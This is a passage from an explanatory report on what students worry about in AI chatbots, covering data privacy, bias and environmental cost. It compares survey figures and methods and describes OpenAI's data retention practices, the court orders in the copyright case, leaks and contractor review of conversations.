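# Data privacy, bias and environmental cost: what students worry about in AI chatbots, and whether it changes their use

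## Student chatbot use and what a survey of concerns measures

University students and school pupils use AI chatbots to explain difficult ideas, summarise reading, plan essays and write computer code. Many of them also report worries about chatbots. Three come up repeatedly in surveys: companies may store or reuse what students type, the answers may disadvantage or misrepresent some groups of people, and the data centres that run the chatbots use electricity and water. Researchers have tried to find out how many students hold each worry, how well it matches the real risk, and whether worried students use chatbots any less.

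### Chatbots, training and inference

A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. An early example is ELIZA, introduced in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, which imitated a psychiatrist by matching patterns in the user's sentences and rearranging them according to a script. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* that most educational chatbots before ChatGPT followed fixed rules or identified the intent of a question and returned a prepared answer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, composes a new reply each time. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large collection of text. The surveys of the past two years cover this kind of chatbot.

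Training is the process of building such a model. The developer's software shows the model some text, compares its guess at the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that later guesses are slightly better. After many repetitions, and further rounds that teach the model to hold a useful conversation, the developer fixes the numbers and releases the product. Inference is the computation that answers one prompt, which is the text and any attached files that a user sends. The numbers don't change during inference, and the computers produce the reply piece by piece.

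Pasting an essay into a chatbot therefore does not immediately change its model, but the company may keep the essay and use it to train a later model if its terms and the student's settings allow that. A model also picks up much of its bias in training, and that bias then appears in its responses during inference. Training uses a large amount of energy before the model is released, and inference uses a little with every prompt.

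### What students use, and how many

Most students use general products that anyone can open in a browser. ChatGPT is the most popular among American teenagers, with 59% using it, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini and 20% for Meta AI, according to survey data charted by Scientific American. These products have free and paid plans, and the choice of plan can affect privacy as well as features. Some students can also use a campus chatbot, which their university provides under its own name or contract and which is usually built on a commercial company's model.

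*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reported that 38% of undergraduates in the United Kingdom said their institution provides AI tools, up from 9% in 2024. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, has run the survey every year since 2024. When asked which tools, students most often wrote ChatGPT, then Microsoft Copilot, and a few named models their university had developed. Some specified the premium version of ChatGPT, which has stronger data protection, but others did not, so some may have meant only that their university lets them use the free version.

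The most quoted figure on how common use is comes from the same survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates, in which 95% said they use AI in at least one way. That figure covers more than chatbots, since the list of uses included Google Translate, Grammarly and automatic captions on YouTube, for hobbies and paid work as well as study. Generating text with a tool such as ChatGPT was ticked by 56%. In answer to a separate question, 94% said they used generative AI in preparing assessed work, which is closer to what most people mean by students using chatbots.

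American figures are lower, partly because the question is about frequency. In Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026), 57% of college students use AI in their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five use it daily. Only 13% of the 4,000 students in that survey never use it for schoolwork, according to Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork.

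### From awareness to behaviour

Reports on student worries often conflate four things, one of which is awareness. Suppose a researcher asks Ines, a hypothetical second-year history student, whether she has heard that companies may keep users' prompts, that chatbot answers can be biased, and that chatbots use energy and water. If she has heard all of this, she is aware of the issues.

The researcher then asks which of these worry her. Ines names privacy and the environment but not bias, because she has never noticed a biased answer. Both are concerns, meaning worries that a student reports when asked, whatever the student then does. The researcher asks whether either makes her less likely to use a chatbot for her studies. Ines says only the environment does, so it is also a deterrent. With her permission, the researcher then looks at her account. She sent 60 prompts in October and 85 in November,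 when two essays were due.

Ines is aware of three risks, concerned about two and deterred by one, and her recorded use went up. A newspaper could cite one of her answers to report that she worries about AI, or another to report that she does not care.

Even the account log does not quite settle whether Ines's worry about energy reduced her chatbot use. Without that worry, she might have sent 100 prompts in November. Nobody can directly observe how much one person would have used a chatbot without a worry, so researchers need a comparison group or an experiment. She may also have changed how she uses it, for example by deleting her name from an essay before pasting it in, and a count of prompts would miss that. Many studies instead record willingness to use, a stated intention that may not match either a student's worries or their logged use.

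Real students also sometimes use chatbots despite their concerns. Chen and colleagues' own survey, at the University of Oulu in Finland in May 2024, had only 37 student respondents, but it asked about both concerns and use. About 17 marked privacy as a concern. Four had not used generative AI for study in the previous six months, and three of those four gave privacy as a reason. So at least 13 of the students concerned about privacy had used the tools anyway. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026), a study of university students in several language settings, likewise found that concerns did not necessarily stop students from using the tools.

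Another difficulty is that most surveys rely on people to report their own behaviour. In a survey of US college students published by Dartmouth (2026), 8% said they copy and paste AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers did. The wide gap suggests that some students understate their own copying, though both figures could be true if students judge all their peers by one careless classmate.

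### The wording of the question

A tick-list lets respondents mark as many of the listed answers as apply, while respondents answer an open question in their own words. The two formats can produce very different results. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who chose from a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy. Among those given no list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list.

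The same effect can occur with concerns about chatbots. A student who would never have brought up water consumption can see it on a list, agree that it is bad, and tick the box. Stephenson and Armstrong offered students thirteen possible reasons for being "less likely to use AI tools for your studies", plus an option for students who were fully comfortable. Between 18% and 32% of students chose each of privacy, bias and environmental impact. Elsewhere in the survey, students could explain in their own words how AI had affected their student experience. Those who thought it had made things worse wrote about harder assessments, false accusations of cheating, unfairness, weaker skills, isolation and jobs. None of the themes in the report was privacy, bias or the environment. The comparison is loose, since a student can object to a data centre's electricity use without thinking that it has made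 university life worse. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to put the same question to two random halves of a sample, one with the list and one without it.

A tick-list can also understate how common a worry is, because people skim long lists and mark fewer items than they would if they had to answer yes or no to each. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* reports a 2018 test of both formats on 4,581 US adults, with questions about unwelcome experiences such as losing a job. The yes-or-no format gave figures 8 percentage points higher on average, but the order of the items from most to least common hardly changed. A tick-list is therefore better for ranking students' worries than for estimating how many students hold each one, provided that the options appear in shuffled order. In one Pew test, 57% of people picked whichever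 trait was listed first and 42% picked whichever was listed last.

*Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026) combines privacy and security into one option in its list of "primary concerns", and mentions bias only as an example of an ethical concern. A respondent who ticked one of these options could have been worried about security rather than privacy, or about an ethical issue other than bias.

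Other researchers use a graded scale. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), from the Politecnico di Milano, had students complete the statement "I am discouraged from using GenAI in my studies because" by rating each reason, including privacy, from "not at all" to "a great deal". A scale records how strong a worry is, but the reported share of discouraged students can change a lot depending on whether researchers count those who answer "a little".

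Neutral answers cause a similar problem because they can be grouped with either side. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), a survey of humanities and social science students, found that 57% were satisfied with how AI tools protect their privacy, 37% were neutral and 6% were dissatisfied. It would be accurate to report that 43% were not satisfied or that 94% were not dissatisfied. In the same survey, 88% rated ethical issues in AI use as important or very important, but that is easy to agree with and doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. Agree/disagree scales are also prone to what survey researchers call acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read.

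### The sample, the margin of error and the funder

A survey can recruit students from a panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, or it can invite anyone who sees a link. Analysts usually weight a panel's answers to match the population. In Dartmouth's survey of its own undergraduates, for example, women made up 56% of respondents but 50% of the student body, so weighting by gender would count each woman's answer as a little less than one and each man's as a little more. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) describes this survey. About a quarter of the college's undergraduates replied, for a $20 gift card, and the college published their answers unweighted. For a national comparison, the researchers put similar questions to a weighted panel of 1,003 US students. The results were fairly close on some points, such as the share who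 use AI to explain difficult concepts (66% at Dartmouth and 61% nationally).

Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences between survey respondents and other students, such as enthusiasm for AI. Metzgar (2026), in *Student Use of Generative AI in Higher Education*, analysed a 2024 survey of 3,839 students in 16 countries that the Digital Education Council, an industry membership body, had circulated through mailing lists and social media. In the survey, 86% of respondents reported using AI for their studies. Metzgar warns that students already interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, which would inflate the figure. A larger sample of similar volunteers would have the same bias.

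Some people on paid online panels answer at random to collect the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) put trap questions to 11,114 American adults from such panels, and 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Insincere respondents often say yes to everything, and they disproportionately claim to be between 18 and 29, the age of most students. In a survey that asks about worries one at a time, they would inflate the figure for every worry.

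The margin of error covers none of this, because it measures only the chance variation in random sampling. If a share *p* of *n* people give a certain answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,054 students and an answer near 50%, that comes to 3 percentage points, the figure Stephenson and Armstrong give. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), in its guide *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 and notes that the calculation does not apply to opt-in online polls. Stephenson and Armstrong do not explain how the polling company Savanta recruited their students, so their 3-point margin is best taken as a minimum.

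Comparing two years requires even more care. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (2025) had 1,041 respondents. Even if both samples were random, a result near 20% would have to change by about 3.4 percentage points between that edition and the next for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Finally, Dartmouth College funded its own survey, and Kortext, a company that sells study software to universities, sponsors HEPI's. One of the HEPI survey's answer options, summarising and note-taking from textbooks, gives Kortext's product as its example, and that option came second among all uses. *Students hate AI, and they can't stop using it* (Furze, 2026), an essay by an education consultant, advises treating the headline percentages from HEPI and the Digital Education Council as a guide to direction and rough size, because of who backs the surveys. That is sensible for figures on use. A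 software vendor might also prefer low totals for worry, but it has no obvious stake in whether students tick environmental impact more often than privacy.

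## Where privacy, bias and environmental cost rank among students' worries

Between December 2024 and December 2025, environmental impact overtook data privacy among the reasons British undergraduates gave for using AI less. In the HEPI survey, 1,041 students responded to a list of possible deterrents for the 2025 edition, and 1,054 did so for the 2026 edition by Stephenson and Armstrong. Ten reasons appeared on the list in both years.

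| Reason for being less likely to use AI | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being accused of cheating | 53% | 42% | −11 |
| False results or hallucinations | 51% | 35% | −16 |
| Biased results | 37% | 32% | −5 |
| Institution discourages or bans AI | 31% | 21% | −10 |
| Not enough done to protect my data privacy | 23% | 18% | −5 |
| Unfair to students who do not use AI | 21% | 19% | −2 |
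| Tools too expensive | 20% | 17% | −3 |
| I will learn more without AI | 18% | 20% | +2 |
| Models trained without authors' consent | 16% | 15% | −1 |
| Environmental impact | 15% | 23% | +8 |

Environmental impact rose from last place to fourth. Bias stayed third, well behind the fear of a cheating accusation but close to the fear of false results. Privacy fell from fifth to eighth.

Eight of the ten reasons that appeared in both surveys became less common in 2026, perhaps partly because the list grew. Stephenson and Armstrong added three options that year: that the benefits of AI have been oversold (14%), that AI is hard to access (12%) and a general dislike of new educational technologies (8%). Adding up the percentages gives the average number of reasons each student ticked. For the ten shared options it fell from 2.85 to 2.42, but with the three new ones the 2026 average was 2.76, so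 students gave nearly as many reasons as before, spread over a longer list.

If all ten old options had shrunk in the same proportion, bias would have fallen to 31%, privacy to about 20% and environmental impact to 13%. The actual figures were 32%, 18% and 23%. So bias fell no more than the list as a whole, and privacy fell slightly more. Students may also have become less worried in general, but that can't be separated from the effect of the longer list using these totals. Neither explanation fits environmental impact, which rose by half.

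### Testing the changes against chance

Savanta polled a different thousand or so students each year, so the results would differ somewhat even if British undergraduates' views had not changed. A two-proportion test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true share were the same in both years.

For environmental impact, 15% of 1,041 students is about 156 people, and 23% of 1,054 is about 242. Together that makes 398 of 2,095 students, or 19.0%, which is the best estimate of the shared figure if nothing changed. The standard error, roughly the typical size of a chance gap between two such samples, is

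√(0.190 × 0.810 × (1/1,041 + 1/1,054)) = 0.0171,

or 1.7 percentage points. The observed gap of 8 points is 4.7 times as large. By convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would manage one time in twenty. It would exceed 4.7 about three times in a million.

The same steps give a standard error of 1.8 points for privacy, so its 5-point fall is 2.8 standard errors. A change at least that large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. The standard error for bias is 2.1 points, because shares nearer 50% vary more from sample to sample. Its 5-point fall is 2.4 standard errors, which would occur by chance about once in 60 tries. By this test, all three changes are statistically significant.

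Bias only just passes the significance test. HEPI rounds its percentages, so a fall from 37% to 32% could be as small as 36.5% to just under 32.5%. That would be 1.9 standard errors, which is below the cut-off. Privacy would still pass after the same adjustment, at 2.3. Comparing ten options at once also creates a fair chance that one will pass by luck, which is another reason to doubt the weakest result.

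Weighting weakens all three results, because a sample in which some answers count for more than others carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. The effective sample size measures this loss and is calculated as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight on each student's answer. If half the students had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, a sample of 1,054 would carry about as much information as 843 unweighted answers. Neither edition of the survey gives its effective sample size. The fall in worry about bias would stop being statistically significant if weighting had reduced each sample's effective size by a third, the fall in worry about privacy if it had reduced it by just over half, and the rise in worry about environmental impact only if it had reduced it by more than four-fifths. A reduction of a third would be large for a sample weighted on characteristics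 such as gender, institution type and year of study.

If the students Savanta recruited worry less about privacy than other students do, the 18% is too low. But if they were equally unrepresentative in both years, that error would not affect the difference between the years. HEPI used the same company in the same month both times, so the comparison is probably sounder than either figure alone. It would be unreliable if Savanta had changed where it recruited students, and no statistical test on the published percentages could detect that.

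The rise in environmental concern is therefore very likely real. The fall in privacy concern is probably real too, although the longer list may account for most of it. The evidence that fewer students are put off by bias is weak.

### What the HEPI privacy option asks

The privacy option reads "Not enough is done to protect my data privacy". To tick it, a student has to think both that the protection is inadequate and that this puts them off using AI. Someone who worries about the privacy of their essays but trusts their university's contract with Microsoft would leave it blank. So would someone who thinks the protection is poor but uses ChatGPT as much as ever. The wording also doesn't specify whether the company, the university or the government should do more.

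The environmental option is worded "The environmental impact", so a student can tick it without any opinion on whether somebody is doing enough about it. This makes it easier to choose, and the difference in wording may explain some of its 5-point lead over privacy in 2026. But the wording of both options stayed the same from one year to the next, so it cannot explain why one rose while the other fell.

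One possible reason for the fall is that more students now have a campus chatbot. The share who said their institution provides AI tools rose from about a quarter to 38% between the two polls, and students with a university account have some reason to think their data is protected. This is a guess, because Stephenson and Armstrong do not compare the privacy answers of students with and without such tools.

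The 6% dissatisfied with privacy protection in the Chinese survey also suggest that questions about its adequacy draw lower figures than questions about worry.

### Privacy in other surveys

Other researchers have reported much higher figures for privacy. The most quoted comes from the Digital Education Council's *AI Adoption Is Nearly Universal Among Students, But Confidence Is Not* (2026), which reports that 56% of students in Latin America expressed concern about data privacy when using AI tools. The regional sample is easy to miss because the article compares these students' use of AI (92%) with the 86% in the Council's global survey of 2024. Part of that apparent growth could be a difference between Latin America and the rest of the world. The article, dated 13 March 2026, gives neither the fieldwork dates nor the number of respondents.

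Studiosity's *Student Wellbeing 2026 UK Report* (2026) is a closer comparison with HEPI. Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, commissioned YouGov to survey 10,330 students in nine countries between 17 October and 22 November 2025. The 2,373 UK students were polled only weeks before HEPI's. YouGov asked them for the three most stressful parts of using AI. Being wrongly accused of cheating came first, at 52%. Privacy and security of data came joint second with ownership of their work, at 40%.

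That 40% is more than double HEPI's 18%, and much of the gap comes from the format of the question. The ten percentages in Studiosity's chart add up to 300, so every respondent apparently named three stressors, whether or not three things bothered them. Somebody choosing three of the ten at random would pick privacy 30% of the time. HEPI's students could tick as few reasons as they liked, or say that nothing put them off.

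The percentages may also describe different groups of students. Studiosity does not specify whether all AI users answered the question or only the 60% who reported at least a little stress, but the comments printed beside the results all come from students who reported stress. If only stressed users answered, 40% of them would be 24% of AI users. Since 71% of the UK sample had used AI for their studies, that would be about 17% of all students, close to the HEPI figure.

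In one of those comments, an undergraduate in their forties described their stress as "Thinking the company will give my data to the university," which differs from the usual privacy worry about companies training models on prompts.

The share of students counted as discouraged by data privacy concerns depends heavily on the cut-off. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* surveyed design students in Milan in September and October 2025, and 219 of them rated the deterrents on a graded scale. Data privacy discouraged 80% of them at least "a little", 54% at least "a moderate amount", 37% at least "a lot" and 21% "a great deal". Depending on the cut-off, the same answers give a figure near HEPI's 18% or above the Digital Education Council's 56%.

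The students were also divided, with about as many answering at one end of the scale as at the other. In an article for the higher education site Wonkhe, Exeter Students' Guild likewise described students' views on data privacy and AI ethics as diverse and sometimes conflicting.

The highest figures come from California State University (CSU), the largest public university system in the United States. Its *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) summarises an autumn 2025 survey of 94,060 people, of whom 80,626 were students and the rest staff. The survey asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a series of statements. The *CSU AI Survey* page from CSU East Bay, one of the system's campuses, lists these statements, including "I worry about AI's impact on personal privacy" and "I am concerned about the environmental impacts of AI".

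About 86% of respondents at CSU East Bay at least somewhat agreed with the privacy statement. The six-point scale has no neutral option, so students with no real opinion had to agree or disagree, and "somewhat agree" is an easy choice. The statement is also about AI in general, so a student could agree because of facial recognition cameras and still be comfortable pasting an essay into a chatbot.

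Like the Digital Education Council's 2024 survey, this one may be skewed by self-selection. eCampus News' *Dissecting higher ed's complex–yet promising–relationship with AI* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 students were invited, so only about one in six replied. The university warns that the results may not represent everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026) quoted a student who had not taken part and who rarely uses AI because of its environmental impact, but one interview cannot show how many similar students the survey missed.

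The table sets out the five privacy figures in order of size.

| Source | Students | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates, December 2025 | Ticked inadequate privacy protection as a reason for being less likely to use AI | 18% |
| *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* | 219 design students in Milan, September–October 2025 | Discouraged "a lot" or "a great deal" by worry about data privacy | 37% |
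| Studiosity | 2,373 UK students (full sample), October–November 2025 | Named privacy and security among the three most stressful parts of using AI | 40% |
| Digital Education Council | Students in Latin America, published March 2026 | Concerned about data privacy when using AI tools | 56% |
| CSU East Bay | About 2,280 respondents at one Californian campus | Agreed at least somewhat that they worry about AI's impact on personal privacy | 86% |

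### Why 56% and 18% do not contradict each other

The Digital Education Council's 56% measures how many students are worried, and HEPI's 18% measures how many are put off using AI. Both could be true of the same group. Suppose that 560 of 1,000 students worried about privacy, and that 180 of those were put off using AI because they thought too little was done to protect their privacy. The other 380 would worry but carry on using AI, much as Ines did.

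To measure the share of students who are worried but undeterred, a researcher would have to ask the same students both questions. The 38-point difference between the two published figures is not a reliable estimate of that share, because the two organisations surveyed different people on different continents, in different languages, and the Council's students did not have to judge whether the protection was adequate.

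The ranking of worries varies somewhat less between surveys than the percentages do. In both UK surveys, more students worried about being accused of cheating than about privacy (42% to 18% in HEPI's, 52% to 40% in YouGov's). In Latin America, more students feared that AI would make learning too shallow (65%) than worried about privacy. In Milan, 71% of students were discouraged a lot or a great deal by inaccuracy, 53% by wanting to do the work themselves, 46% by ethical concerns and 37% by data privacy. Jisc's *Student perceptions of AI 2025* (2025), from the agency that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, lists misinformation as a major worry among students and privacy as another.

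A worry's rank depends on which other options the survey offers. Privacy came joint second of ten in YouGov's list and eighth of thirteen in HEPI's, but three of the reasons ranked above it in HEPI's list (false results, biased results and environmental impact) were not options in YouGov's.

### Environmental impact and bias in other surveys

Few surveys have an environmental question comparable to HEPI's. KPBS (2026), San Diego's public broadcaster, reported that 8 in 10 student respondents at the city's colleges and universities worried about the effects of AI on creativity, privacy, the environment and job security. The survey used agree-or-disagree statements for all four subjects, and the similar level of agreement across such different subjects suggests that the format accounts for much of it. When most students agree with every statement, it is hard to tell which worry matters most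 to them.

In the UK, Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, reported that over 50% of students in another survey said significant concerns about ethical and environmental threats discouraged them from using generative AI. That is more than twice HEPI's 23% for environmental impact, but it also covers ethical threats, so it could include students troubled only by the use of artists' work without permission. The Milan questionnaire has a similar problem. The option "I have ethical concerns" ranked second only to inaccuracy, with 29% of students discouraged a great deal, but it may cover worries about energy, bias, copyright or cheating in unknown proportions.

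There are even fewer comparable figures for bias. Neither the YouGov list nor the Milan one includes it, and the Californian questionnaire has only the statement that "AI has the potential to reduce human biases", which measures hope more than worry. The Digital Education Council reported that 56% of students worried about the fairness of AI in evaluating their work, but that concerns teachers grading with AI, while HEPI's option concerns the answers students get. HEPI's 32% is therefore almost the only recent figure from a national poll for bias as a deterrent, and the poll leaves unclear what students mean by bias. Some may be thinking of a one-sided summary of a political debate, and others of a stereotype about an ethnic group.

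### Gender, subject and country

Men and women gave almost the same answers on all three worries in HEPI's 2025 survey. Biased results put off 37% of both, privacy put off 24% of men and 22% of women, and environmental impact put off 16% of men and 13% of women. If the sample was split about evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of around 4 points, so neither difference means much. Women were more likely than men to be put off by fear of a cheating accusation (59% against 45%). Stephenson and Armstrong do not break down the 2026 deterrents by gender or subject, so it is unclear which students account for the rise in environmental concern.

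In Studiosity's UK report, privacy was the second most common source of stress among students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (44%) and among law students (39%). Humanities and social science students were more worried about false accusations (66%) and other students using AI to get better grades (42%). The subject differences for privacy look small, since the average was 40%.

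Countries are hard to compare using different questionnaires, so the 56% from Latin America does not prove that students there worry more than students in Britain. YouGov's survey is better for comparing countries because it included students from all nine in the same study. Studiosity's *2026 Australian Student Wellbeing Report* (2026) covers 1,234 students. Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* (2026) reported that 52% of them ranked being falsely accused of cheating among their top three fears, the same share as in the UK. It listed privacy breaches among their other main concerns but gave no percentage. The article appeared in June 2026, but the interviews took place the previous autumn, so it is not evidence of any change since the UK results.

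Newer figures should come from California, where the researchers repeated their survey in 2026. They scheduled a preview of the findings for 30 September, according to *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), a session listing from EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education. If they kept the statement about environmental impacts, the two rounds could show whether concern there is rising as it has in the UK. About four in five of the San Diego students already agreed with the statement in 2025, so that share has little room to grow. A shift from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" would be easier to detect.

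## Privacy: what happens to a student's prompts, and what students disclose

A student who ticks "data privacy" in a survey may have any of several fears in mind. One way to separate them is contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the setting in which someone gave it, rather than as secrecy. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes two kinds of norm within the theory. Norms of appropriateness cover what is suitable to reveal in a given setting, and norms of distribution cover where the information may go afterwards. A student who tells a tutor about an illness to get an extension has lost no privacy, but would lose it if the tutor told the student's landlord.

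Students may worry that a chatbot company will use their prompts to train later models, that its employees or contractors will read them, that a leak will expose them, or that their own university will look at them. Each can happen without the others, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the rest. HEPI's privacy option covers all four, so the results don't distinguish students who worry about training from those who worry about tutors seeing their prompts.

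Suppose Ines, the history student, has to write a reflection on a group presentation. Her draft includes the sentence "Tom missed two meetings because of his depression." She pastes the draft into ChatGPT for help with the wording. Tom told the group about his illness to explain his absence, and Ines has now passed that information to a company without his knowledge. What happens to the draft depends mostly on which kind of account she uses. The terms below are from OpenAI, whose chatbot students use most. Google, Microsoft and other companies set their own.

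### The draft in a personal account

On ChatGPT's free plan, OpenAI stores both the student's draft and the reply. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and archiving it does not change how long OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI stores the text on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere.

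The company may also train on it. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so paying for a personal subscription does not switch it off. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its data sets before training. Software might therefore remove Tom's name, but it is less likely to disguise a description that anyone in the group would recognise.

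Ines can opt out in the settings by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". This applies only to new conversations, so turning it off the day after she pastes the draft would be too late for that draft. She could also have used a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

People may also read the draft. OpenAI allows a limited number of employees and outside service providers to see users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. The company logs all access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want "reviewed or used".

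If Ines deletes the chat, it disappears from her account immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company must keep it for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from her account. If she uploaded the draft as a file, a copy may remain in her account's file library, because deleting a chat does not delete files saved there.

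Deletion does not affect a model that has already trained on the draft. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have extracted such passages with targeted prompts. Models are much more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in the data than a sentence that occurs once, so the chance that a stranger could extract the sentence about Tom is small.

### The draft in a university account

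If Ines's university has bought ChatGPT Edu, the version OpenAI sells to universities, she could use that instead. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company would not train on her draft unless the university chose to share its data. The university's administrators, not Ines, would decide how long the system keeps her chats.

The university can also access students' prompts. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes an auditing tool that gives an organisation time-stamped records of conversations, uploaded files and memories, which are notes ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, Edu customers can also have this access, but only an owner of the university's workspace can grant permission to see the messages themselves. With that permission, staff could retrieve the sentence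 about Tom and see when Ines typed it. University policy determines when staff may do this, and it is unclear how often they do.

Universities tend to describe the contract by what it prevents the company from doing. Sonoma State University's support page *How does OpenAI ensure data privacy and security for educational institutions* lists encryption, custom retention periods and the ban on training among the benefits. Encryption protects a student's draft from someone who intercepts it or steals a disk, but not from an administrator with permission to read it.

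| Fear | Personal account (Free, Plus or Pro) | ChatGPT Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Allowed unless the user opts out, and the opt-out covers new chats only | Off unless the university opts in |
| Reading by company staff or contractors | Allowed for abuse, support and legal matters, and for improving models unless the user opts out | No use of chats to improve models by default |
| Leaks | The company holds chats until the user deletes them, then for up to 30 days | The university sets how long the company holds chats |
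| Sight by the university | No administrative access | Possible with a workspace owner's permission |

Switching from a personal account to a university one therefore reduces the first two risks and creates the last. A student who mainly fears being accused of cheating, the most common deterrent in the HEPI survey, might reasonably prefer the personal account.

### Leaked and shared conversations

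Private text has leaked from chatbots in several ways. One risk is that a chatbot will repeat private text it was trained on. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot trained on messages from the KakaoTalk app, faced accusations in 2021 that its answers contained real people's addresses and bank details.

In 2023, private conversations with Google's Bard, now called Gemini, appeared in Google's search results. Nezhad and colleagues note that later reports traced this to Bard's sharing feature. Sharing a conversation creates a web page, which search engines can list unless the site blocks them. Students who work in groups have a reason to share chats, and a student who sends her group a link would expect only the group to read it.

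*Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* reports that in September 2025 some website owners began to find unusual entries in Google Search Console, a tool that shows them which searches led people to their pages. The entries were more than 300 characters long and read like requests to a chatbot for help with a relationship or a business problem. Two consultants, Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić, ran tests and came to believe that OpenAI was sending users' actual ChatGPT prompts to Google as searches. If they are right, strangers could read text from people who had never pressed a share button. The entries contained only what users had typed, which protects a person named in a prompt less than it protects a user asking about a business problem.

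### Court orders

The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its users' conversations as evidence. In May 2025 the court ordered the company to preserve them, including those that users deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also covered temporary chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. A student who deleted a chat from a free account that June could reasonably have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep it.

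The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. In October OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

The publishers also asked to examine a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work, arguing that this would better protect users. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer on 7 November 2025 and ordered the company to produce the whole sample, because a complete analysis also required conversations that seemed irrelevant, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that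 she found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted the use of the evidence.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

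The practical risk to an individual student from these orders is low, because the readers are lawyers and their experts and the logs carry no account details. Removing those details protects Ines more than Tom, since his name is in the text itself and would stay there unless software caught it. The orders also show how much the legal exception in OpenAI's deletion terms can cover.

### Contractors who read conversations

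The fear that people read chatbot conversations gained firmer support in September 2026, when Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Some of those conversations contained sensitive personal information. The readers reportedly include hundreds of contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI anonymises the conversations first but has acknowledged that some sensitive details may remain visible (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*). A year earlier, contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots had described users giving their real names and other private information (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they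 can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In an earlier privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented by accepting its terms, which warn that prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

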